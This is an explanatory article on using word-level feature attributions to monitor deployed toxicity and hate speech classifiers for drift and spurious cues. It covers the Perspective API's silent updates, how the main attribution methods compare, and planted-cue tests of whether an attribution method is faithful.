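# Monitoring deployed text classifiers with feature attributions to detect drift and spurious cues

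## Why text classifiers need monitoring after release

A content classifier is a model that scores a text for a category such as toxicity, hate speech, spam or danger. Platforms, news sites and forums use these scores to decide whether to publish a post, hide it or hold it for a human moderator. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, then use it for months or years while slang, topics, users and rules change. Monitoring means checking whether the classifier still works as intended during that time. A team can compare its decisions with correct labels, but in moderation these labels are scarce and slow to obtain. Feature attributions, which estimate how much each word contributed to a score, provide evidence that doesn't require such labels.

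### From text to decision

Many text classifiers split text into tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed list. An insult with an asterisk in place of a vowel then breaks into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Transformer model that reads the raw bytes of a text instead and scores its toxicity from 0 to 1. This model held up better than its rivals when letters were replaced with lookalikes, such as "4" for "a", but every model tested got worse as the share of replaced letters rose.

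The operator chooses a threshold, or cut-off, that turns the score into a decision. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, an example comment scores 0.9 out of 1.0 for toxicity. An older guide from the Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, gives a default threshold of 0.8, so its software would stop that comment. Other operators choose a threshold based on the errors they can tolerate. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. Among those that caught at least 85% of toxic comments in a validation set, they kept the one with the best overall accuracy measure.

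The threshold also determines which comments moderators review. In the workflow that the Coral Project describes, a commenter may revise a comment that scores above the threshold. If the new version still scores too high, the software sends it to a moderator, who accepts or rejects it. Comments below the threshold are published immediately. Moderators can therefore identify false alarms, but a toxic comment that scores below the threshold is not recorded as a mistake unless a reader reports it.

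Labels that do arrive often come late. Lees and colleagues had human annotators label stored traffic offline, and Xin and colleagues note that a live system may have to rely on delayed reviews or weaker substitutes. Careful labelling is also expensive, and annotators can still disagree. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers judge each of 10,000 tweets for a Persian hate speech dataset. Their agreement was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

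### Drift and spurious cues

Let x be a text and y its correct label. In the traffic that reaches a classifier, P(x) describes how often each kind of text arrives, and P(y | x) describes which label is correct for a given text.

Input drift is a change over time in P(x), the distribution of incoming texts. Engineers also call it covariate shift or data drift. For example, a classifier trained in 2018 may later receive posts about everyday life that contain "doomscrolling" or "long covid", terms that were not in its training data.

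Concept drift is a change over time in P(y | x), the label that is correct for a given text. In British usage, "gammon", a cut of ham, also became a political insult, so a moderator would now judge some of the same sentences differently. Such words are hard to classify because the old meaning survives. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon of 19 words with both harmless and derogatory senses, and they discuss shifts in words such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". Concept drift can also happen overnight, when a platform rewrites its rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) treats the policy as a state that changes over time, and a new state can add a label or move the boundary of an old one. According to *CoPE* (2025), platforms have historically changed their rules faster than they could update their classifiers. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective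 Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of texts and labels, which would include input drift.

The share of harmful posts, P(y), can also change while harmful and harmless posts each look the same as before. This is usually called label shift. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of insults and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. On a forum where 2% of posts are insults, about a quarter of its flags are correct. If a hostile group arrives and insults rise to 10%, nearly two thirds of its flags are correct, so the classifier seems to moderators to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

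A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the decision. Because the classifier learns the cue in training, the fault can be present from the first day. Identity words are the best-known example. Fortune (2017) reported a toxicity score of 87% for the phrase "I am a gay black woman". Drift can make an old cue cause more errors, for instance when a harmless topic that contains the cue becomes popular.

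Feature attribution can help find spurious cues. It gives each word or token in a text a number that estimates its contribution to one classifier score. The number is positive if the word raised the score, negative if it lowered the score, and near zero if it made little difference. If a classifier gives a harmless sentence about a football club a toxicity score of 0.87, for example, most of the total attribution might fall on one word in the club's name. Calculating attributions requires the text and the classifier but not the correct label, so a team can do it the day a post arrives. Attribution drift is a change in the distribution of these numbers over time.

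### Evidence that language change harms classifiers

Hate speech classifiers do worse on texts written long before or after their training data. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and others that found drops of more than 10 to 15% in a standard accuracy measure. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models for the same problem, including GPT-4o, several sizes of the open FLAN-T5 and mT0 models, and two commercial moderation services. These models are now old, but the study's design is worth examining in detail.

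The first experiment used English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, dated 2017 to 2022. The researchers asked each model to classify posts as respectful or toxic, and calculated F1 for each year and label. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of posts given a label that belong to it, with recall, the share of posts belonging to a label that the model identifies. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts over the period and better at recognising harmless ones. In the researchers' example, mT0-large's F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations of words and miss newer ones.

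A change in the mix of posts could also explain the change in the published scores. FLAN-T5-small apparently called every post respectful, so its F1 on harmless posts is 2p/(1 + p), where p is their share of the sample. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 29%. F1 on a class drops when that class becomes rarer, even if the model treats each kind of post as before. The last column below is calculated by holding each model's 2017 recall and false-alarm rate constant and changing only the mix of posts.

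| Model | Hateful-post F1, 2017 | Hateful-post F1, 2022 | 2022 value expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Perspective API | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The calculation is approximate because it assumes that every model classified the same posts. Even so, label shift accounts for most or all of the decline for these three models, so changing language can explain little of it.

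The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each sentence with an edited copy of itself. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 Reddit sentences and replaced one word in each with a neologism from 2020 to 2023 that kept the meaning, so the label should stay the same. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs, with FLAN-T5-large the worst at 16%. GPT-4o did so in 9% and the Perspective API in 3%. Several models never changed their answer, but mostly because they gave every text the same label. The experiment did not also swap in familiar synonyms, so some of the changed answers may reflect sensitivity to any edit.

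The researchers ranked the models on four widely used hate speech test sets and compared those rankings with the results of the two experiments. Seven of the eight correlations were negative, but all eight confidence intervals included zero, so the researchers had no clear evidence that a good score at release predicted robustness to change.

The Persian tweets span 2013 to 2022. A classifier trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023 reached an F1 of 0.91 on tweets from 2021 and 0.88 on 2022, but only 0.57 to 0.65 on 2013 to 2015. This test runs backwards in time, and the early tweets may be harder to classify, because GPT-5, with no task-specific training, also fell from 0.91 on 2022 to 0.51 on 2015. To better estimate the effect of drift, we can compare the first classifier with a second one that Bokaei and colleagues trained on tweets from all ten years. The second classifier had no consistent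 advantage on 2021 and 2022, but it scored 6 to 12 points higher on 2013 to 2015, which is a substantial difference, though much smaller than the first classifier's full drop in F1.

Errors can also increase while the usual summary statistics barely change. Xin and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments, and tested it on a sample from 2017. Their measure of overall change in the text was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30, and the average toxicity score hardly moved. Yet the share of all comments that were toxic and missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 percentage points, and attacks on identity groups rose by 3.3 points. The classifier still caught 84.5% of toxic comments, close to its 85% target, so part of the increase in misses may come from a larger share of toxic comments in the later sample. The researchers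 could count the misses only because they had labels for every comment. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the same problem in guard models, the classifiers that screen the prompts and answers of AI systems, as their traffic changes.

### The Perspective API

A classifier can also change while the language it scores stays the same. The best-documented case is the Perspective API, a free scoring service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. It covers 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*,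 found 241 research papers that used or studied it.

Their survey describes a scoring service that its users understood poorly. The service scored each text without its conversation and read only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.8 on a real site does not mean that 80% of such comments are toxic. Researchers nevertheless applied score thresholds that they chose separately for each study and often did not report. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers they could pin or a log of changes. It announced some updates in an online group, but warned that it could not announce them all.

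Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 web sentences with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from about 25,000 to about 5,000. Because the texts were identical, neither input drift nor a change in the share of harmful posts can explain the difference. At a site with a fixed threshold and similar traffic, the moderation queue would have shrunk for no reason visible in the site's own data.

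The update also affected published comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, the toxicity results of 13 models changed, as did 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

Many of the individual score changes look like repairs. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for some texts with disguised or compound obscenities. The old scores suggest that the earlier model reacted to surface features of harmless words, but outsiders cannot confirm this or determine when the repair was made. A new model went live in December 2021,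 but Lees and colleagues state that it initially served only ten newly added languages, which did not include English.

The last change is the end of the Perspective service, which will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Staff at the forum software company Discourse have recommended moving to general language models. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets, so operators can at least compare a successor's scores with the old ones. A successor may have the same problem. For example, OpenAI's moderation service offers its current model under a name ending in "latest", and that name may later refer to a different model.

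An operator who had tracked word attributions through the 2023 rescoring could have seen whether the word "Semen" lost its weight, but would still have had to judge whether the new pattern was better. An identity word that raises scores from the day of release may keep the same weight indefinitely, even if that weight was never justified. Monitoring therefore has to check both whether the basis of the classifier's decisions has changed and whether that basis is acceptable.

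## Computing word-level attributions for a text classifier

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate feature attributions, and two sound methods can give different answers for the same classifier and sentence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these differences to choices that users rarely see, above all what a method compares the text with and how it represents a missing word. Most definitions in this section follow that paper's taxonomy.

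Let x be a text of d words and f(x) its score. Here the score is usually the classifier's raw output, called the logit, which can be any number and which a fixed formula later turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Let φ₁ to φ_d be the attributions of the words. Most methods compare the text with a baseline x′, which stands for an absence of information, such as a row of blank placeholders. They aim for a property called completeness:

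φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

If a sentence scores 3 and the blank row scores −1, the attributions of its words should add up to 4.

### Deleting one word

The simplest method scores the text, removes one word, scores it again and subtracts:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

A word's attribution can be computed as the amount the classifier's score falls when that word is deleted and the rest of the text is unchanged. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to words, phrases and the internal numbers of language models. It also used deletion for error analysis. If removing a word improves a decision, the model was probably giving that word too much weight.

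Deletion needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on a hosted service whose internals are hidden. A text of d words takes d + 1 calls, one for the full text and one for each copy with one word removed. Its weakness is that it tests each word only with all the other words present. It also doesn't guarantee completeness.

### Gradients

A classifier represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, which typically holds several hundred numbers. The gradient ∇ᵢf lists how fast the score f would change if each number in token i's embedding increased slightly. One forward pass through the model computes the score, and one backward pass, from the score to the input, computes the gradients for all tokens. This requires the model's weights, so it is impossible on a service that returns only scores.

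The gradient norm condenses each list into one number. The usual version, L2, squares the entries, adds them and takes the square root:

φᵢ = √( Σⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢⱼ)² )

The L1 version adds the absolute values instead. A plain mean is riskier because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that it did poorly at locating planted cues. A gradient norm measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the token's embedding. It is never negative, so it can't show whether the token raised or lowered the score.

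Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds the results:

φᵢ = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

Gradient-times-input estimates how much the score would fall if a token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the score keeps changing at its current rate. The estimate can be positive or negative, and computing it takes a single forward and backward pass.

That assumption often fails because scores tend to level off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises by 0.993, almost its full range, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Likewise, an insult in a plainly toxic post can have a gradient near zero even though it accounts for most of the score.

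### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients addresses this levelling-off by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the text:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

In practice, the software calculates the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the path, averages the gradients, and multiplies the result by the difference between the token's vector and its baseline vector. In the example above, this recovers the full 0.993.

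Integrated gradients satisfies completeness exactly, apart from the error of using a finite number of points. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blank row gradually turns into the text. At each value of α, the score's rate of change is a sum with one term per token, the gradient for that token times its total change from blank to text. Integrating this rate over the whole path gives f(x) − f(x′), and each token's attribution is its share of that total. A team can therefore check its calculation by adding up the attributions. If the sum doesn't match the difference in score, the team needs to use more points.

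The method needs the model's weights and a forward and backward pass for each of m points. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 points as typical, and Bastings and colleagues found little benefit in increasing the number from 100 to 1,000.

Most points on the path correspond to no real text, since no word lies halfway between a placeholder and "idiot". *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes one version that follows a bent path better suited to word vectors, and another that replaces one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. In the second version, completeness assigns the whole difference in score to the replaced word. With enough points, it must therefore give the same number as deletion with the same placeholder, but it requires many times the computation.

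### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the classifier near one text with a simple weighted sum of words. It makes M copies of the text with random words blanked out and scores each copy. It then chooses weights b₀ to b_d that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ_z π(z) [ f(z) − b₀ − Σᵢ bᵢzᵢ ]² + Ω(b)

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps word i and 0 otherwise, and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The penalty Ω favours simple answers, often by setting small weights to exactly zero. The attribution of word i is bᵢ, roughly the average effect of including that word in partly blanked copies of this text.

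LIME requires only the classifier's scores, and it calls the classifier M times, once for each perturbed copy of the text. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, 1,000 copies worked better than 100, and 3,000 worked little better than 1,000. LIME's sparsity penalty can delay the detection of a cue that is slowly gaining influence on the classifier, because the cue's attribution may stay at zero for some time.

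### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a text, the words are the members. Let v(S) be the score when only the words in a set S are present and placeholders stand for the rest. Now add the words to the blank row one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of word i is the average amount by which the score rises when that word arrives:

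φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain word i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random ordering.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score among words with all four of these properties: the attributions add up to the total, two words with the same effect in every context get the same amount, a word that never changes the score gets zero, and a word's attribution for the sum of two classifiers is the sum of its attributions for each. SHAP is a family of methods that apply Shapley values to classifiers.

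The calculation needs only scores, but a lot of them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that deletion requires one altered text per word, whereas exact Shapley values require all 2^d combinations. That is over a million for a post of 20 words. Software therefore samples. It can draw random orders and average the increases, or it can use KernelSHAP, which fits the same kind of weighted sum as LIME. KernelSHAP drops the penalty, forces the attributions to add up correctly and gives a copy with k of its d words this weight:

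π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d, so copies that keep nearly all or almost none of the words get the most weight. Including every possible copy gives the exact Shapley values.

KernelSHAP's token rankings can be mostly noise when it uses few perturbed copies of a text. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran it repeatedly on a BERT sentiment classifier and restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed. With 200 copies per review, two runs shared about one of their five highest-ranked tokens. With 8,000 copies, they shared an average of 3.7. Rankings were less stable for longer texts.

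### Two toy classifiers

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 2 when a text contains both "you" and "idiot", and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word from "you idiot" lowers the score from 2 to 0, so deletion attributes 2 to each word, for a total of 4. Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "you" is added first, it contributes 0 and "idiot" then contributes 2. In the other order, "idiot" contributes 0 and "you" contributes 2. Each word averages 1, for a total of 2.

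Another classifier gives a score of 2 when a text contains "idiot", "moron" or both. In a text with both, deleting one insult leaves the score at 2 because the other is enough, so deletion gives each word an attribution of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever insult is added first raises the score by 2 and the other adds 0, so each again averages 1.

To apply the gradient methods, we let a and b vary from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), so the score is 2ab for the first toy and 2(a + b − ab) for the second. At the full text, where a = b = 1, the gradient for a is 2 in the first toy and 0 in the second, the same as deletion gives. Along the path from the blank text, where a = b = α, the gradient is 2α in the first toy and 2(1 − α) in the second, and both average 1 over the path.

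| Method | Both words needed | Either insult suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME, equal weights and no penalty | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

LIME's agreement is partly luck, since its fitted sum predicts a score of 1.5 for the full text in the first toy example and 2.5 in the second, while the true score is 2 in both.

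The second toy example matters more for monitoring, because abusive posts often contain several insults. Suppose 10% of posts with "idiot" also contain "moron", and the share later rises to 50%. The average deletion score of "idiot" falls from 1.8 to 1.0, and its average Shapley value falls from 1.9 to 1.5, even though the classifier and its response to "idiot" on its own haven't changed. This problem affects every method that accounts for context to some degree, but deletion is affected most.

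### Logit or probability, signed or unsigned

The function that turns a logit into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Suppose a word adds 2 to a post's logit. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 if the logit goes from 0 to 2, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if it goes from 4 to 6. Measured in probability, the word's attribution is about 25 times smaller in the second case, so a general rise in hostility would make every insult seem to lose influence.

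Logits are the better choice for most monitors. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that uses them by default, because in classifiers with several categories a change in one category's logit alters the probabilities of all the others. Probabilities have the advantage that operators set thresholds on them, but a team can convert a threshold to a logit instead. For example, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of about 1.39.

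Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between explaining the probability and explaining the logit affected integrated gradients but made little difference to the simpler gradient methods. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p). That factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change the tokens' ranking. But it varies along the path that integrated gradients follows, and it varies between texts. It therefore affects a word's average gradient over thousands of posts, even if it doesn't affect the ranking within each post.

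Signed and unsigned attribution scores can also give different averages. If a word raises the classifier's score by 1 in half of its posts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its signed average is 0 and its unsigned average is 1. The signed average shows the overall direction of the word's effect, and the unsigned average shows how much the classifier responds to the word. A team can compute both from the scores of any signed method, but a gradient norm provides only the unsigned average.

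### What stands for a missing word

Nearly every method needs a way to represent a missing word. A team can delete the word, which shortens the text and may leave it ungrammatical. It can also replace the word with a padding, unknown-word or mask token, or replace the word's embedding with a vector of zeros or the average of all embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* recommends a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to the score itself.

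A placeholder works best if the model learned in training to treat it as a gap. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token for a model trained to predict masked words at every position. It warns that models trained only to predict the next word have no such token, and that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. BERT learns the mask token in pretraining but usually doesn't see it during fine-tuning. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is one reason the unknown-word token mostly worked better than the mask token in LIME. For integrated gradients on the same model, the mask token was usually the better baseline. Another option is to block the model from attending to the missing token, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does for vision-language models.

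Unfamiliar placeholders can push the score in one direction, an error known as missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumour" to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blanked, although the tumour is still visible. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. A moderation team could do the same with a few hundred posts. The bias varies with the share removed, so it is a bigger concern for LIME and SHAP than for deletion, because their copies of the text may lose half their words. Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by rescaling and shifting the logits, preferably with a separate correction for each share removed. Their language tests used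 medical exam questions, so the benefit for toxicity classifiers is unproven.

Filling the gap with plausible words and averaging the scores keeps the text more natural, but the attribution then measures how much the removed word added to what its context already suggested. In "you are a complete ___", the most likely words include other insults, so the average score stays high and the removed insult gets little credit. A neutral placeholder shows more directly which words the classifier reacts to.

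### From tokens to words

Classifiers that split words into pieces produce attributions for the pieces, but moderators think in whole words. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP values of a word's pieces, which preserves the total. If three pieces have values of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.5, the word gets 1.2. An average would give 0.4, and it would tend to shrink whenever a disguised spelling breaks the word into more pieces. Gradient norms have no meaningful total to preserve, so a reasonable substitute is to join the gradients of all the pieces into one vector and take its norm.

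Even adding up the SHAP values of a word's tokens doesn't remove the effect of the split. Suppose the tokeniser splits "idiot" into two pieces in the earlier toy classifier, which needs both "you" and "idiot". The score is 2 only when all three tokens are present, so each token gets two thirds. After merging, "idiot" has 1.33 and "you" has 0.67, although the two words are equally necessary. If a new tokeniser kept "idiot" whole, both words would have 1, and a monitor would record a 25% fall for "idiot" even though the classifier's behaviour hadn't changed.

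Blanking out whole words from the start avoids this problem. It also leaves fewer items to test and works for classifiers that read raw bytes. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, in tasks that depend on words, removing whole words gave much more reliable results than merging finer scores afterwards. The study used speech, so its support for text is indirect, but the toy example shows that the same problem exists in text.

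### Freezing the settings

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two sets of attributions reveals something about the model only if both sets rest on the same choices. The same logic applies to one monitor at two points in time. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define the quantity a monitor tracks as a distance between two sets of explanations:

d( S(f, old data), S(f, new data) )

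S is the explanation method, and it is the same on both sides of the comparison. If S also changed, the distance would reflect both the change in the data and the change in method. In the first toy example, replacing the blank baseline with one that already contains "you" changes the integrated gradients attributions from 1 for each word to 0 for "you" and 2 for "idiot". A dashboard would show the insult's influence doubling, even though only the baseline had changed.

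Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that report attributions. Several of them adapt easily to a log that a team keeps with its monitor:

| Setting | Example entry | Possible false signal if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Logit for "toxic" | All attributions shrink or grow |
| Unit | Whole words, with a fixed splitting rule | Words with several pieces shift |
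| Missing word | Mask token, text length unchanged | Totals shift in every post |
| Sampling | 40 copies per word, with stored seeds | Attributions become noisier |
| Rescaling | None | Values start to depend on post length |
| Software | Library and version number | Any of the above, through a new default |

The example specifies copies per word because a fixed 2,000 copies per post would give noisier KernelSHAP values if posts became longer. The extra noise may then register as drift in a statistical test.

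Retraining a classifier can change its gradient norms even when its scores stay the same. Suppose a new version has embeddings twice as large and its later layers compensate exactly. It gives every text the same score as before, but all its gradient norms are half as large. Gradient times input doesn't change, because the larger embedding cancels the smaller gradient. Attributions from whole-word deletion don't change either. Comparisons between versions should use one of these two methods or another that doesn't depend on the scale of the embeddings.

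Sometimes a team has to change a setting, for instance when a library is no longer maintained. It must then recalculate the attributions for its reference window, the earlier texts it compares new ones against. It can do this only if it kept those texts and the old classifier.

### The cost of explaining 10,000 posts

On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Yang and colleagues measured 33.4 seconds per review for KernelSHAP with 2,000 copies, or about 17 milliseconds per call. The estimates below apply this figure to 50-word posts and assume that a forward and backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass alone.

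| Method | Needs | Calls per post | Time for 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient times input | Weights | 1, with backward pass | 8 minutes |
| Deletion | Scores | 51 | 2.4 hours |
| Integrated gradients, 100 points | Weights | 100, with backward pass | 14 hours |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | Scores | 1,000 | 46 hours |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | Scores | 2,000 | 93 hours |
| Exact Shapley values | Scores | about 10¹⁵ | 600,000 years for one post |

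Newer hardware and larger batches would reduce all of these times, and bigger classifiers would increase them, so the ratios between the times are more reliable than the hours. On a hosted service, the time depends mainly on the number of requests. At ten requests per second, deletion would take 14 hours and KernelSHAP 23 days.

Monitoring often needs fewer copies than explaining a single decision, because it averages attributions over many posts and random errors partly cancel. If sampling gives each attribution a typical error of 0.5, the average over 400 posts that contain a word has an error of about 0.025. For a new slang term that appears in only 20 posts, the error is about 0.11. KernelSHAP with 200 copies, which takes about ten hours for the sample, may be adequate for common words but too noisy for the rare ones that often matter most in drift.

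Yang and colleagues compute Shapley values faster by training a second model to predict them directly. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, or about eight minutes for the sample. To build its training set, however, they used a slower and more stable estimator that takes 184 seconds per review. That is over ten days of computing for 5,000 reviews, which a team would have to repeat for every new classifier. The second model also learns from old texts, so its predictions are least reliable for new vocabulary.

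A team with a list of suspect words can save more time by deleting only those words. Measuring one word takes two calls per post, or about six minutes for the sample, and doesn't require access to the weights. However, this shortcut can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to list. Gradient times input covers every word in about the same time, but it requires the weights and helps only if it can find such cues in the team's classifier.

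## Testing an attribution method with planted cues

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A team choosing a method therefore needs to test its faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used.

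Moderators can't tell by eye whether an attribution method shows what the model relies on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared LIME with attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much a model draws on each token. On film reviews, the attention weights agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence, but removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more than removing the words with the highest attention weights.

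Planting a cue gives the team a known answer to test the attribution method against. The team adds an artificial word that determines the label, trains a classifier to rely on that word, and checks whether the method ranks it first.

### The procedure

The protocol that Bastings and colleagues proposed has six steps:

1. Choose a cue, such as the token "#1", that occurs nowhere in the data.
2. Copy some training texts, insert the cue at random positions, and set each label according to the cue. Add these copies to the original data, and build a separate test set in which every text contains a cue.
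3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and a control of the same design on the original data.
4. Verify that the first classifier uses the cue.
5. Run the attribution method on the cue test set and rank the tokens in each text.
6. Measure how close to the top the cue appears.

In their experiments, the added copies made each dataset 20% larger. That was enough for the classifiers to learn the cue, and they did not do much worse on ordinary texts. On the toxicity data, BERT, a widely used Transformer model from 2018, lost 0.2 points of accuracy.

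Without step 4, a poor result could come from the classifier rather than the attribution method. The classifier trained on mixed data should label nearly all the cue texts correctly, and the control about half, because a random choice of cue decides each label. The BERT classifiers scored at least 99.7% on all nine cue test sets, and the controls scored 50%.

High accuracy doesn't quite prove that the cue was the most important token in every text. If a harmless comment contains a cue for "harmless", the classifier would probably make the same decision without it. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which the cue contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

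### Three types of cue

A single-token cue alone determines the label, with "#0" meaning harmless and "#1" meaning toxic. A classifier that learns this cue behaves like one that reacts to an identity word wherever it appears.

With a token-in-context cue, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present. A real classifier might likewise treat a club's name as toxic only in comments that mention a rival club.

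With an ordered-pair cue, the order of two tokens determines the label, which is harmless if "#0" comes before "#1" and toxic if "#1" comes first. Bastings and colleagues compare this with film ratings, where "3 out of 10" predicts a negative review but the same words in another order don't.

For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged. The classifier then has to learn the combination rather than treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

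### Precision at k and mean rank

Let k be the number of tokens in the cue, so k is 1 for a single token and 2 for the other types. Precision at k is the average share of the cue that appears among the k highest-ranked tokens:

p@k = average over texts of (cue tokens in the top k) / k

Mean rank is the average depth at which the last cue token appears. Its best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

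Suppose a method ranks the two tokens of a pair 1st and 40th in one comment, and 1st and 2nd in another. Precision at 2 is 0.5 in the first comment and 1 in the second, averaging 0.75. The lower-ranked token's rank is 40 in the first comment and 2 in the second, averaging 21. Precision alone would not show how low the method ranked one token in the first comment.

### Results on Wikipedia comments

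The toxicity data consisted of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. Besides BERT, Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one token at a time. The table gives precision at k, with mean rank in brackets.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
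| BERT, gradient times input | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.70 (4) | 0.50 (65) | 0.47 (41) |
| BERT, integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 (3) | 0.46 (92) | 0.18 (31) |
| BERT, LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 (1) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |
| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.54 (26) | 0.56 (13) |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 (1) | 0.68 (16) | 0.88 (5) |
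| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| LSTM, LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 (1) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |
| LSTM, random order | 0.03 (27) | 0.07 (36) | 0.06 (36) |

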